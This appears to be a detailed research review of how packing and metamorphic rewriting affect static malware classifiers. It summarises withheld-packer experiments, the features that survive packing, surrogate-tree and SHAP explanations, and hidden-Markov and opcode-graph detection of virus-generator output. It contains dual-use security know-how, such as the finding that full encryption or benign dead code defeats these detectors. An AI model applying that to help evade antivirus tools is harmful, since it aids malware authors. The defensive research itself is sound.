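Malware authors often write their own packers, so a classifier will have to classify files from packers that were missing from its training data. A withheld-packer test simulates this by leaving one packer out of training and testing the classifier on files from that packer. Aghakhani and colleagues ran the test nine times, each time training on files from eight packers and testing on files from the ninth. They used 5,235 benign and 5,235 malicious files from each packer, which gave 83,760 training files per run.

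The table gives the 2020 results. The last column comes from a different experiment, in which the random forest, trained on the wild dataset, classified the lab files.

| Packer in the test | False positive rate, withheld | False negative rate, withheld | Balanced accuracy, withheld | MalConv accuracy, withheld | False positive rate after training on wild files |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Petite | 5.16% | 4.47% | 95.2% | 55.0% | 74.85% |
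| MPRESS | 5.43% | 4.53% | 95.0% | 52.0% | 89.93% |
| Themida | 6.21% | 3.29% | 95.3% | 52.9% | 43.41% |
| PELock | 7.30% | 3.74% | 94.5% | 52.5% | 60.79% |
| UPX | 11.21% | 4.34% | 92.2% | 61.0% | 50.46% |
| Obsidium | 17.42% | 3.32% | 89.6% | 59.4% | 82.10% |
| tElock | 43.65% | 2.02% | 77.2% | 57.7% | 99.28% |
| PECompact | 47.49% | 2.14% | 75.2% | 54.5% | 66.48% |
| kkrunchy | 83.06% | 2.50% | 57.2% | 52.6% | 100.00% |

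For kkrunchy, the balanced accuracy works out as follows:

((100 − 83.06) + (100 − 2.50)) / 2 = 57.2%

That is only slightly better than guessing, even though the classifier caught 97.5% of the malware. The study reports this result as an F1 score of 0.70, which makes the classifier look better than it was. F1 combines precision and recall. In a test with equal numbers of malicious and benign files, labeling every file malicious gives a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1, for an F1 score of 0.67.

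The random forest performed fairly well on six of the nine packers, but even its lowest false positive rate, 5.16% for Petite, is too high for an antivirus product. The good results also depended heavily on fragments of resource data that most of these packers leave readable, which a new packer might not do.

The test may also be too easy because some of its programs may have appeared in training, packed differently. The eight training packers were used to produce 41,880 benign files, but the wild dataset has only 17,043 benign programs, so many programs must have appeared in training more than once under different packers. Unless the researchers kept all versions of a program on the same side of the training/test split, the classifier could have recognised parts of a familiar program instead of generalising to a new one.

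Which packers cause errors also depends on the model. In a 2020 study by Aghakhani and colleagues, with PELock withheld from training, the support vector machine had a false positive rate of 61.32%, against 7.30% for the random forest. MalConv did little better than guessing on most packers. It missed 82.52% of the malware packed with Petite and flagged 89.92% of the benign files packed with MPRESS. The researchers caution that their training sets were 20 to 30 times smaller than the 400,000-file set originally used to train MalConv.

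MalConv did much better in the withheld-packer test that Gibert and colleagues ran in 2024 than it had in 2020. They trained it on 36,000 unpacked files and 8,000 files from each of seven packers, then tested it on the eighth. Balanced accuracy, calculated from the published rates, was 91.7% for UPX, 91.1% for Themida and 86.2% for MPRESS, compared with 61.0%, 52.9% and 52.0% in 2020. The two studies differ in size, files and training mix, so the improvement can't be attributed to any one of these. It does show that raw-byte networks are not inherently limited to the near-random results MalConv had in 2020.

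In 2024, even the strongest model, LightGBM, still made more errors on files from a packer it had not trained on. Across UPX, Themida, Enigma and MPRESS, its false positive rate was between 1.06% and 1.66% when the training data included files from the tested packer, and between 4.25% and 7.08% when it did not. The false negative rate rose from under 1% to between 2.05% and 7.50%.

Results were worse for three tools that encrypt a program or load it directly into memory. When each tool was withheld from training, LightGBM's balanced accuracy in 2024 was between 59% and 75%. Training on files from the same tool raised accuracy to 93% for one tool but lowered it to about 50% for the other two, because the model labelled almost every file benign. Theory predicts accuracy of about 50% when encryption hides everything that separates the classes. MalConv reached 95% on one of those two tools after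 the same kind of training, so that tool's files did contain usable evidence that LightGBM's features failed to capture.

### Between real-world files and repacked files

The withheld-packer test changes one packer at a time. Aghakhani and colleagues also trained on one of their two datasets and tested on the other, which changes most of the packers at once. The 2020 random forest, trained on wild files and tested on lab files, missed at most 1.72% of the malware for any packer, but only because it classified most files as malicious. Its false positive rates ranged from 43.41% for Themida to 100% for kkrunchy.

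In a similar test in 2024, Gibert and colleagues trained LightGBM on 72,000 BODMAS files, divided equally among packed and unpacked, benign and malicious, and tested it on files they had packed themselves. The false positive rate was between 6% and 15% for UPX, Themida, Enigma and MPRESS. These rates are much lower than the 2020 figures, but LightGBM still flagged 11.73% of benign files packed with UPX, even though UPX was the most common identified packer in both classes of BODMAS. For the three encrypting or memory-loading tools, the false positive rate was between 56% and 98%.

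The reverse test is closer to the problem antivirus companies face. They can buy or download well-known packers and add files packed with them to their training data, but they cannot do that with a malware author's private packer. When the 2020 random forest was trained on files from the nine lab packers and tested on packed files from the wild dataset, it wrongly flagged 7.27% of the benign files and missed 41.84% of the malicious ones.

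*Decoding the Secrets of Machine Learning in Malware Classification* (2023) used malware from a commercial feed without unpacking it and found, more encouragingly, that static models seemed able to detect files protected with off-the-shelf packers. This is compatible with the withheld-packer results if the training set included files packed with the same packers. The paper also warns that newer protective tools could be designed to defeat static models.

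Detecting packing itself seems to carry over to unfamiliar packers more easily than detecting malware does. *Packed Malware Detection Using Grayscale Binary-to-Image Representations* (2025) reports that models trained on a varied set of known packers could recognise files from many unfamiliar packers as packed. Different packers often change a file in similar ways, but those changes alone don't show whether the program inside is malicious.

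One response to packing is to run the program as well as analyze it statically. *MLxPack* (Sun, Abuhamad and colleagues, 2022) tested seven learning methods on more than 107,000 files, using ten packers, and found that combining static and dynamic features raised accuracy by about 2 to 3 percentage points over using one kind alone.

Aghakhani and colleagues split their files at random instead of training on older files and testing on newer ones, so their experiments do not measure how a classifier's performance changes over time. They list this as a limitation. In practice, a new packer often appears together with new malware, so error rates could be higher than in a test that changes only the packer. The packers they used also date from the 2010s or earlier. Gibert and colleagues add newer packing tools, but their files are from 2019 and 2020, and they do not order them by date either.

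### Identifying the malware family

Some classifiers identify the family a malicious program belongs to, which helps analysts decide how to respond. Packing impairs this task more than detection. In 2024, Gibert and colleagues trained LightGBM on unpacked malware from 53 families, and it identified the right family for 90.6% of unpacked test files. After they packed the same files, accuracy fell to 26.7% for UPX and 32.5% for MPRESS. For the encrypting and memory-loading tools, it was between 2% and 4%, close to the 1.9% expected from guessing.

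With 40 packed files added to the training data from each family that had them, the UPX result was still 26.7%. Training on files from the same packer helped much more. In a separate 2024 experiment with 17 families, LightGBM's accuracy on UPX files was 87.6% when its training data included files packed with UPX, but 37.3% when UPX was the packer withheld from training.

Unpacking a file before classifying it avoids the problem when it works, but to use a packer-specific unpacker, an analyst must first identify the packer. *Semantic Validation of Packer Identification Tools* (2026) measured how mistakes in identifying the packer affect classification. Correcting the identification tools led to the choice of suitable unpackers, which raised one malware classifier's accuracy from 90.2% to 99.3% and another's from 89.4% to 98.8%.

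### A classifier that uses only imported functions

In *Delphi Scanner*, Brahimi, Cohadon and colleagues (2026) trained a small neural network only on the ordered list of Windows functions in each file's import table, without using bytes or opcodes. It was 95.35% accurate on 38,073 test files. It flagged 758 of 19,037 benign files, a false positive rate of 3.98%, and missed 5.32% of the malicious ones.

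Brahimi and colleagues measured the effect of packing by unpacking 106 malicious programs packed with UPX and testing the network on both versions. It detected 97.16% of the unpacked versions and 92.08% of the packed ones. The researchers attribute the difference to the import table, which in a packed program mostly lists the functions that the unpacking routine needs.

The loss is small, but it was measured on only 106 packed files and corresponds to about five of them. No whole number of detections out of 106 gives 92.08%, so the network may not have processed every packed file. UPX is also a mild form of packing, because it keeps at least one import from each library that the original program used. Brahimi and colleagues had also removed files with too few imported functions from their main dataset, which may have excluded some of the more heavily packed programs.

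A more serious problem is that the packing test contained no benign files. Brahimi and colleagues suggest that the unpacking routine's imports still helped the network recognise malware, but legitimate programs packed with UPX contain the same kind of routine. Without packed benign programs, the experiment cannot rule out that the network simply learned to treat UPX as a sign of malware, which would also lead it to detect most of the packed files.

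## Which bytes and opcodes remain informative after packing

The withheld-packer tests measured what happens when the packer changes. In 2020, Aghakhani and colleagues tested what a classifier can learn when the packer stays the same, training and testing a separate random forest on each of their nine packers. Recognising the packer was no help because every file in a given test shared it. The forests still reached F1 scores of 0.92 to 0.97, so the packed files must have contained other evidence that separated malicious programs from benign ones.

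The researchers looked for that evidence by listing the 50 features that contributed most to each forest and by training further classifiers on one type of feature at a time. The table gives the 2020 results.

| Packer | False positive rate | False negative rate | F1 | Byte n-grams in top 50 | Section features in top 50 | Accuracy from opcode n-grams alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Petite | 3.54% | 3.17% | 0.97 | 38 | 9 | 89.01% |
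| UPX | 3.95% | 4.98% | 0.96 | 17 | 23 | 77.04% |
| Obsidium | 5.53% | 4.39% | 0.95 | 30 | 14 | about 50% |
| Themida | 6.45% | 3.23% | 0.95 | 50 | 0 | about 50% |
| PELock | 7.21% | 2.70% | 0.95 | 48 | 1 | 88.72% |
| tElock | 6.06% | 8.85% | 0.93 | 2 | 40 | about 50% |
| MPRESS | 8.10% | 4.18% | 0.93 | 47 | 3 | 88.27% |
| PECompact | 9.93% | 6.02% | 0.93 | 16 | 24 | 65.75% |
| kkrunchy | 9.38% | 6.93% | 0.92 | 20 | 23 | 77.25% |

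Byte n-grams and section properties accounted for 405 of the 450 entries in these lists. No opcode n-grams appeared, although every forest used at least 1,000 of them in its trees.

Raff and Nicholas call the usefulness of byte n-grams on packed files counter-intuitive, since packing is supposed to scramble the bytes. Whether byte n-grams work on packed files matters in practice because deployed detectors use them. In *Zipf-Gramming*, Raff, Curtin and colleagues (2025) report that n-grams of six to eight bytes gave their deployed malware detectors the best accuracy, and that they had found no other approach small and fast enough for many uses.

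Part of the 2020 result may come from an earlier layer of packing. Before the researchers repacked the files, all of the malware was already packed, but only about three-quarters of the benign programs were. A classifier that detected this first layer perfectly and used nothing else would label all the malware correctly but only about a quarter of the benign files, for a balanced accuracy of about 63%. The forests did far better. Traces of which packer produced the first layer could also have helped them, but the researchers found more direct sources of evidence too.

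### Opcodes from a packed file

A disassembler translates a packed file's unpacking routine correctly, but may then turn compressed data into instructions that the program never executes. If those instructions contained nothing useful, we would expect accuracy of about 50%, which is what Aghakhani and colleagues found for Obsidium, tElock and Themida in 2020. The 89.01% accuracy for Petite is harder to explain, and they do not say why the packers differ so much.

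Some original code or its statistical patterns may have survived compression, or the opcode features may have indirectly measured size. TF-IDF weights depend on how frequent an n-gram is in the file. If an unpacking routine contains a certain opcode pair ten times, that pair makes up 0.1% of a disassembly with 10,000 pairs but only 0.01% of one with 100,000. The weight can therefore indicate roughly how long the program is even if none of its own instructions are readable, so high accuracy from opcodes doesn't prove that a classifier has found malicious code.

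### Headers, imports and the Rich Header

*Static Malware Detection & Subterfuge* points out that a packer has to leave the PE header readable. In the 2020 single-packer tests by Aghakhani and colleagues, classifiers using only header fields were more than 90% accurate for every packer, and those using only section properties were between 91.23% and 96.72% accurate.

The size of the initialised data, meaning data with values already set when the program starts, was the most useful header field for every packer except UPX. Malicious files had more initialised data than benign ones with five of the packers, including Themida and Obsidium, and less with MPRESS, PELock and Petite. With UPX, the two distributions were very similar. A rule based on this field that works for Themida would therefore make mistakes on Petite.

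Imports show the same problem. In 2020, a classifier using only imported functions was 89.11% accurate on files packed with UPX, but imports were useless for files packed with tElock, Themida or kkrunchy, which keep few or none of the original imports. Even where imports survive, they can be misleading. RegCloseKey, a function that closes an entry in the Windows settings database, appeared in 53% of malicious files and 16% of benign ones after packing with Obsidium, but in 16% of malicious files and 29% of benign ones after packing with UPX. The programs came from the same collection, so the reversal comes from which imports each packer keeps and which programs it managed to pack.

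In Aghakhani and colleagues' 2020 study, a classifier using only the Rich Header reached 89.03% accuracy on Themida files. Themida, UPX, Petite, PECompact and tElock always kept this header, while the other four packers removed it in between 70% and 80% of files. The header also helped in the harder test, which trained on wild files and tested on lab files. There, the random forest flagged 74.85% of benign files packed with Petite when it used all features, but 8.44% when it used only the Rich Header. The full version had relied on features that were more informative in the wild files but disappeared after repacking.

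Part of the improvement may come from programs the classifier had already seen, as in the withheld-packer test, because a preserved Rich Header is the same in a wild file and its repacked copy. The classifier that used only the Rich Header flagged every benign file packed with Obsidium, MPRESS or kkrunchy.

Header evidence can also be specific to one collection of files. *Learning the PE Header, Malware Detection with Minimal Domain Knowledge* (2017) reports more than four billion distinct 6-grams in the headers of its training files, but only 1,218 of them occurred in at least 1% of the files. The paper's 5-gram and 6-gram classifiers did considerably worse than its 3-gram classifiers on test files from other sources.

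### Archives and version information

Aghakhani and colleagues looked up where the most important byte n-grams from the withheld-packer tests came from. Many belonged to the headers of CAB archives stored among a program's resources. CAB is a Microsoft format for bundling compressed files, common in installers. In the wild dataset, 6,717 benign programs (39%) and 1,269 malicious ones (4%) contained these header bytes. If the two classes were equal in size, about 91% of the files with such a header would be benign.

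Most of the packers leave resource headers readable even when they encrypt the contents, so the association survives packing. It reflects how the program was distributed rather than what the bundled files do, and malware can also arrive in an installer. The association is strong in this dataset probably because the benign half contains many installers. The same bytes would be less informative in a collection with fewer benign installers.

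These bytes also help explain why the 2020 forest failed on three withheld packers. Only 181 of the benign programs that tElock successfully packed, about 3%, contained a CAB archive, so the bytes the forest relied on were rarely present. kkrunchy removes version information, the resource that gives a program's name and version number, which the forest had learned to use because other packers usually keep it. The researchers also attribute the errors on PECompact to missing archives, but that explanation is less convincing because about a fifth of the benign PECompact files contained one.

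In a 2020 experiment, Aghakhani and colleagues removed all byte n-grams and repeated the test on packers withheld from training. The false positive rate rose for seven of the nine packers, including Obsidium (from 17.42% to 70.09%) and MPRESS (from 5.43% to 28.65%). It fell for PECompact, from 47.49% to 42.75%, and for kkrunchy, from 83.06% to 55.97%. This is stronger evidence of the n-grams' value than a list of important features, because it measures how the classifier performs without them. The n-grams helped the classifier with most unfamiliar packers but on balance hurt it with kkrunchy.

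### What remained after full encryption

If classifiers depend on content that stays readable after packing, a packer that leaves none should defeat them. For their 2020 study, Aghakhani and colleagues built an AES packer that encrypts the entire program with a random key and stores the result as an overlay. The rest of the packed file is the same for every program. The researchers trained a random forest on 11,929 benign and 11,929 malicious files packed with this tool and tested it on 5,113 of each.

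1. With all features, the 2020 forest was 72.67% accurate. Almost all of this came from file size and file entropy. Benign programs in the dataset were larger on average, and encryption preserved the difference. Entropy partly measured size as well, because a larger encrypted overlay brings the average for the whole file closer to the maximum.
2. Without those two features, accuracy fell to 56.85%.
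3. The researchers then selected the byte n-grams and strings again, using a balanced set of files from the AES tool only. Still without size and entropy, accuracy was 50%, the same as guessing.

In theory, strong encryption can leave a program's length visible, and the first result agrees with this. That result would not hold for a collection in which benign and malicious programs had similar sizes.

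The second result, 56.85% accuracy, is more surprising. Guessing on 10,226 test files would almost always give an accuracy within about one percentage point of 50%, so the result was not luck. Aghakhani and colleagues attribute it to their original feature selection, which used data with about twice as many malicious files as benign ones and so favoured patterns that occur in malware.

Encrypted bytes match such patterns only by chance, and a chance match in one file does not recur in another. The selection could therefore have raised test accuracy in two ways. The researchers may have used some of the test files to choose which features to keep. Or the number of chance matches may again have been a proxy for file size, since longer files contain more short strings by chance.

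Feature selection can leak the labels of test files. Suppose researchers examine 1,000 files, half of them malicious, and consider 200,000 meaningless patterns that each occur in ten files. The chance that all ten are malicious is about one in a thousand, so almost 200 patterns will look like perfect signs of malware. These patterns are useless on new files, but they will seem to work if the test set includes some of the same 1,000 files. Selecting features from the training files alone prevents this.

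When a packer hides everything, Aghakhani and colleagues conclude, a classifier has no choice but to label all its files malicious, including legitimate ones.

### What newer models rely on

In 2026, Mohammed and Zhang trained TabNet, a neural network for tabular data, five times on each of six mixes of 8,792 files. Half the files in each mix were packed malware, and only the packed share of the benign programs varied between mixes.

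They explained each trained network with TRUSTEE, a tool that Jacobs, Beltiukov and colleagues (2022) introduced in *AI/ML for Network Security*. TRUSTEE builds a surrogate tree, a small decision tree that imitates a more complicated model:

1. It takes a random sample of the data, labels it with the model's own predictions and trains a decision tree on part of the sample.
2. It tests the tree on the rest and adds the cases where the tree and the model disagree to the data, with the model's labels.
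3. After repeating these steps, it keeps the tree with the highest fidelity, which is the F1 score of the tree's labels measured against the model's. It then cuts the tree down to the branches that cover the most cases.
4. It runs the whole process several times and returns the tree that agrees most often with the others.

When none of the benign files were packed, the most important feature in four of the five runs was a short text string. It came from four common instructions whose bytes are also the codes for letters, and Mohammed and Zhang traced it to programs built with Microsoft's compiler. The string occurred in 3,018 of the 4,396 unpacked benign programs but in fewer than 400 of the packed malicious ones, probably because packing had hidden the instructions. The network used the string mostly as a sign that a file was unpacked.

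Once some of the benign files were packed, bytes from digital signatures became the most important features. When 40% of the benign programs were packed, a typical signature n-gram occurred in about 63% of benign files and 4% of malicious ones. Fragments of text from function names, installers and version information came next in importance. Signature bytes were still the most important feature when every file was packed.

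Unlike an archive header, a signature is not usually left over from before packing, since publishers normally sign a program after packing it. A signature is reasonable evidence for a scanner to consider, but an n-gram shows only that signature data is present, not that the signature is valid. Aghakhani and colleagues also note that valid signatures helped malware such as Stuxnet get past antivirus products.

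Mohammed and Zhang inspected the important features in sample files, with help from security experts, and judged that at least 85% to 90% were unrelated to malicious behaviour. This figure depends on their decision to count opcode sequences as evidence of behaviour. In the mix where 80% of the benign programs were packed, opcode sequences made up seven of the 15 leading features across the five runs and about 23% of the 15 features' combined importance. But they were sequences such as a jump followed by a move and a comparison, which occur in all sorts of software. Someone who required a feature to indicate a harmful action might have put the unrelated share even higher.

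The second model, XGBoost, combines many decision trees. Signature bytes were its most important feature in all 15 runs on the three mixes with the most packed benign files, which suggests that the dataset makes any model likely to rely on them. The results for the mix with no packed benign files are less useful because the published importance scores match TabNet's to three decimal places in all five runs. Two different models are very unlikely to match this closely by chance, so the numbers may have been copied by mistake.

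Mohammed and Zhang also trained XGBoost on EMBER and explained it three times. In one run, all the importance went to a measure of byte entropy, and in another to the import of GetDC, a Windows drawing function. In the third, it was split between a count of web addresses and the frequency of one byte value. They conclude that the classifier relies on one feature at a time.

More likely, the surrogate trees imitated XGBoost poorly. XGBoost was over 95% accurate in these experiments, and a single import could hardly reproduce its decisions. Among the UPX-packed files from the 2020 study, for example, a rule based only on GetDC would have had a balanced accuracy of about 59%. If the trees had imitated XGBoost well, they should also have agreed on which feature mattered.

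### How much a surrogate tree can establish

Fidelity scores would help settle this, but Mohammed and Zhang do not report any. Their settings also give some reason for doubt. TRUSTEE sampled 10% of the data at a time, or about 880 files with more than 56,000 features each, and repeated its inner steps 20 times. Jacobs and colleagues suggest starting with 30% and 50 repetitions, and warn that too small a sample can produce a tree that misses important patterns. The dataset also contains only 4,396 unpacked benign programs, so all five runs on the mix without packed benign files had to use the same ones, which makes agreement between those runs weaker evidence than it seems.

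A surrogate model can reproduce all of a classifier's decisions and still point to the wrong features. In 2022, Jacobs and colleagues used a surrogate decision tree to explain a neural network that distinguished virtual private network traffic from other internet traffic. The tree used only three bytes from each sample and matched every one of the network's decisions. But when they altered those three bytes, the network's F1 score stayed at 0.955. It fell to 0.398 only when they altered the first 128 bytes. The tree correctly showed that the network used technical details at the start of each recording, but the network's performance did not depend on those three bytes in particular.

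Signature n-grams probably behave similarly. A single signature contains many of them, so a model that loses one can use another. Jacobs and colleagues recommend removing the most important features, retraining the model and checking whether its accuracy changes. For malware classifiers, this would mean removing all signature data at once. Mohammed and Zhang report no such test. Their study gives good reason to suspect that the models depend on signatures, but it does not measure how much accuracy comes from them. As Jacobs and colleagues explain, a surrogate tree can reveal a bias, but a tree without suspicious features does not prove that there is none.

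Overlapping features also make importance rankings depend on the model. In the 2020 experiment that used only packed lab files, 29 of the random forest's top 50 features were byte n-grams and none were strings. The support vector machine's top 50 had 12 byte n-grams and 38 strings. Aghakhani and colleagues extracted both types from the same bytes, so the two models may have been using much of the same evidence, encoded as different features.

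Another common method, SHAP, has its own difficulty with overlap. It divides the credit for a prediction among the features. Mohseni, Raff and Gaur (2026), in *Why Is SHAP Not a Reliable Standalone Explanation Framework for Malware Detection?*, analyse a case where m features carry exactly the same information and the model uses only one. In one version of SHAP, each feature's credit is

(prediction for this file − average prediction) / m.

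With four such features, the one the model uses gets a quarter of the credit, and the three it doesn't use get the rest. Packing creates this overlap because it changes entropy, sections, strings and imports together. Another version of SHAP avoids the formula's problem by filling in missing features with values from other files, but this can produce combinations that no real program would have. When Mohseni and colleagues added redundant features to EMBER data, credit moved away from the features the classifiers used, while the classifiers' accuracy stayed the same.

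## Experiments with polymorphic and metamorphic virus generators

Packing hides a program's instructions from a static classifier, whereas metamorphic rewriting leaves them readable but changes them from copy to copy. Antivirus signatures, typically sixteen bytes long, fail against metamorphic viruses because, as *Metamorphism* (2026) explains, the copies share no string that long. A statistical classifier can use weaker evidence, such as how often one opcode follows another.

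Researchers have mostly tested how static classifiers handle polymorphism and metamorphism by using virus generators, programs that produce new viruses for people who could not write them by hand. Some generators also rewrite the code, so the same settings produce a different-looking virus each time. Several later studies build on an experiment that Wing Wong and Mark Stamp ran with such generators in 2006.

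### How much the copies have in common

Before testing a detector, Wong measured how different the generated viruses were from one another (*Analysis and Detection of Metamorphic Computer Viruses*, 2006). Wong disassembled two programs at a time and looked for places where three consecutive opcodes in one matched three in the other, in any order. Because some matches occur by chance, Wong counted only runs longer than five opcodes. The similarity score is the share of each program's opcodes that lie in such runs, averaged over the two programs. If the runs cover 40 of 400 opcodes in one program and 60 of 500 in the other, the score is (10% + 12%) / 2 = 11%.

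The table gives the 2006 results for four generators and for utilities from Cygwin, a collection of Unix tools for Windows.

| Source of the programs | Number of programs | Lowest similarity | Average similarity | Highest similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NGVCK | 20 | 1.5% | 10.1% | 21.0% |
| Cygwin utilities | 20 | 13.6% | 34.7% | 93.4% |
| VCL32 | 10 | 34.4% | 60.6% | 92.9% |
| MPCGEN | 5 | 45.0% | 62.7% | 96.6% |
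| G2 | 10 | 62.8% | 74.5% | 84.9% |

Viruses from NGVCK, the Next Generation Virus Creation Kit, had less in common with one another than ordinary programs did. The ordinary programs were Cygwin utilities, which are probably more alike than most ordinary software, since they come from one project and some pairs were nearly identical. But on any comparison, viruses from the other three generators were much more alike than those from NGVCK. In typical pairs from G2 and VCL32, the matching opcodes were even at the same positions in both files.

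### Training a hidden Markov model on opcodes

A hidden Markov model treats a program as the output of a process that moves among a few hidden states. At each step the process produces one opcode and then moves to another state or stays in the same one. The model consists of three sets of probabilities, which cover the starting state, the moves between states, and the opcodes produced in each state.

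Wong trained the models in 2006 as follows:

1. The opcodes of 160 NGVCK viruses, about 416 per virus, went into one long sequence of roughly 66,650. It contained between 70 and 80 distinct opcodes.
2. Training started from probabilities that were all nearly equal.
3. The Baum–Welch algorithm used the current model to estimate how often the process had been in each state, made each move and produced each opcode from each state. These estimates gave new probabilities, under which the training sequence was more likely than before.
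4. The algorithm repeated this until the likelihood levelled off or it had completed 800 rounds.

Researchers do not specify what the states of a hidden Markov model stand for. *Opcode graph similarity and metamorphic detection* (Runwal, Low and Stamp, 2012) illustrates this with a two-state model trained on about 50,000 characters of English text. After training, one state produced mostly vowels and spaces and the other mostly consonants, although the model had started with no information about either group. Models trained on opcodes have not produced states that are as easy to interpret. *A Survey of Stealth Malware* (2016) calls the meaning of the states in virus models unclear and says they only reflect some latent structure in the code.

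### Scoring a file against a threshold

To score a file, the detector calculates how likely the model is to produce the file's opcodes o₁ to o_T. Many different paths through the hidden states could have produced them, so it adds up the probabilities of all the paths:

P(o₁, …, o_T | model) = Σ start(x₁) · emit(x₁, o₁) · move(x₁, x₂) · emit(x₂, o₂) · … · emit(x_T, o_T)

Here x₁ to x_T are the states along one path. The score is this probability's logarithm divided by T. This is the log likelihood per opcode, which Venkatachalam and Stamp also used.

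Suppose a model has two states and three opcodes, always starts in state 1 and has these probabilities:

| | PUSH | MOV | CALL | Next state is 1 | Next state is 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State 1 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| State 2 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

For the sequence PUSH, MOV, CALL, the path through states 1, 2 and 2 has probability 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.0403. The other three paths add 0.0274, for a total of 0.0678. The natural logarithm of that total is −2.69, and dividing it by the number of opcodes, three, gives a score of −0.90. The sequence CALL, PUSH, PUSH has a total probability of 0.0068 and a score of −1.67. With a threshold of −1.2, the detector would assign the first sequence to the virus family and reject the second.

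Listing every path is impossible for real files, since a virus with 416 opcodes has about 10¹²⁵ paths even with only two states. The forward algorithm instead keeps one running total per state, which takes about 1,700 multiplications for the same file.

Real scores are lower than those in the example because there are more possible opcodes. With natural logarithms, a score of −3.0 means the model assigned the file's opcodes a typical probability of about 5%. A model that assigned equal probability to 75 opcodes at every step would score −4.3.

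### Results on NGVCK viruses

Wong generated 200 NGVCK viruses and divided them into five groups of 40. Wong trained each model on four groups and used it to score the fifth. Holding out each group in turn, with two to six hidden states per model, gave 25 models. Each model also scored 40 Cygwin utilities and 25 viruses from the other three generators for comparison.

In these 2006 tests, seven of the 25 models gave every NGVCK virus a higher score than every comparison file. In the other 18 the scores overlapped, so any threshold produced some errors. For one two-state model, the trade-off looked like this:

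| Threshold | NGVCK viruses detected | Comparison files flagged |
|---|---|---|
| −4.4 | 40 of 40 (100%) | 5 of 65 (7.7%) |
| −3.0 | 39 of 40 (97.5%) | 2 of 65 (3.1%) |
| −2.9 | 36 of 40 (90%) | 0 of 65 |

Wong reports the last column as a false positive rate, but the overlap came from viruses made by the other generators. Runwal and colleagues note that detecting some of these viruses could be considered a feature of the method. If a scanner only has to decide whether a file is malicious, these detections would be correct.

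Wong picked these thresholds after seeing the test scores, so applying one threshold, −4.5, to all 25 models gives a fairer picture. In that 2006 comparison, 17 models caught all 40 viruses, ten flagged none of the comparison files, and overall accuracy ranged from 93.3% to 100%. The number of hidden states made little difference, though models with two states made slightly more errors.

The evidence on legitimate software is much weaker. As in Venkatachalam and Stamp's test, finding no false positives among 40 benign programs is compatible with an actual false positive rate of about 7%. To establish a rate below 0.1% with 95% confidence, Wong would have needed to test about 3,000 benign programs without a false positive. Training 25 models doesn't strengthen the evidence, because all of them scored the same 40 programs.

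The benign programs were also easy to tell apart from the viruses. NGVCK writes its viruses in assembly language, and Wong turned them into executable files with a single assembler, whereas Cygwin's utilities are mostly compiled C programs. A model could separate the two groups by the difference between assembly code and compiler output, without capturing anything specific to NGVCK or to malware. The overlap in scores is consistent with this possibility, since the viruses that resembled NGVCK's had gone through the same assembler.

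The method does not seem to need a perfect disassembly. In *Practical Detection of Metamorphic Computer Viruses*, Govindaraj (2008) replaced the slow disassembly step with a quick scan that produces an approximate opcode sequence. The resulting models still separated NGVCK viruses clearly from other files, and training took 70% less time. Speed matters because a scanner has to extract an opcode sequence from every file it checks.

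### Why heavily rewritten viruses were easy to recognise

Viruses with only a tenth of their code in common are easy to detect as a group, which seems paradoxical. In *Hunting for Metamorphic Engines*, a 2006 conference talk, Stamp called it ironic that the viruses were easy to distinguish from normal code "regardless of the effectiveness of the morphing".

Wong's similarity score is based on runs of matching opcodes in two files. The Markov model is trained on 160 files pooled together, and captures which opcodes are common and which tend to follow which. Two files can therefore share few long runs of opcodes and still have similar opcode statistics.

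A generator's rewriting rules keep these proportions stable. *Metamorphic authorship recognition using Markov models* (Chouchane, Walenstein and Lakhotia, 2008) suggests treating the rewriting engine as an author with a recognisable style. In the paper's example, the engine replaces a certain instruction with probability 0.2 and chooses between two substitutes with probabilities 0.3 and 0.7. If the instruction occurs 100 times, about 80 will remain, about 6 will become the first substitute and about 14 the second. There are more than 10²⁰ ways to choose which 20 of the 100 to replace, so two copies will almost never match, but their totals will be similar.

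Chouchane and colleagues proposed using an engine's rules to predict the instruction counts of its future copies, then comparing a suspect file with the prediction. They reported no test of this in 2008. The method requires the engine's probabilities, which an analyst may have to estimate from captured copies, and the exact calculation is NP-complete in general. *Detecting machine-morphed malware variants via engine attribution* (Chouchane, Stakhanova and colleagues, 2013) later formally defined three versions of the task of attributing malware to an engine.

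If a detector works by recognising a generator's habits, it depends on the generator keeping them.

### A generator that resembles benign programs

*Hunting for Undetectable Metamorphic Viruses* (Lin, 2009) describes a generator that Lin and Stamp designed to evade the Markov detector. Its viruses contained dead code from benign programs, which moved their opcode statistics towards those of ordinary software. Lin reports that the existing Markov detectors could not detect these viruses.

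A virus can score like a benign program and still behave like a virus because the score averages over every opcode in the file, including dead code. More rewriting of the NGVCK kind would not have had the same effect, because NGVCK made its viruses different from one another, whereas Lin and Stamp's generator made them similar to benign files.

Researchers carried out this attack on a detector whose design they knew in full, so it shows that such an attack is possible but not how often malware authors use one. It still limits what can be concluded from the 2006 results. High accuracy on NGVCK viruses shows that one generator's output had recognisable statistics, and there was no reason to expect the next generator's output to share them.

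### Comparing opcode graphs

Runwal and colleagues looked for a measure that might withstand such changes better. They represented each program as a graph with one node for each opcode, in which the arrow from opcode i to opcode j is labeled with the probability that j comes right after i. In one of their examples, MOV occurs 18 times and CALL follows it three times, so the arrow from MOV to CALL has the value 3/18, or about 0.17.

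To compare programs A and B, with N opcodes under consideration, they calculated

score(A, B) = (1/N²) (Σ |a_ij − b_ij|)²

where a_ij and b_ij are the arrow values in the two programs and the sum covers all pairs of opcodes. Identical graphs score 0 and the maximum is 4, so a low score means similarity. Suppose there are two opcodes, with values of 0.5 and 0.5 for the first and 0.8 and 0.2 for the second in program A. If program B has 0.9 and 0.1, then 0.6 and 0.4, the differences add up to 1.2 and the score is 1.44 / 4 = 0.36.

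The detector scores how much a suspect file differs from a known member of the virus family and flags the file if the score is below a threshold. In 2012, Runwal and colleagues tested it on 200 NGVCK viruses and 41 Cygwin utilities. The highest score between two viruses was 0.525, and the lowest between a virus and a benign program was 0.588. Any threshold between those values separated the two groups without error, as had the best Markov models.

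On the graph score, two benign programs usually differed about as much as two NGVCK viruses, whereas on Wong's measure the viruses had varied much more than benign programs. This supports the explanation of the paradox, because the graph score ignores long runs and compares only what tends to follow each opcode.

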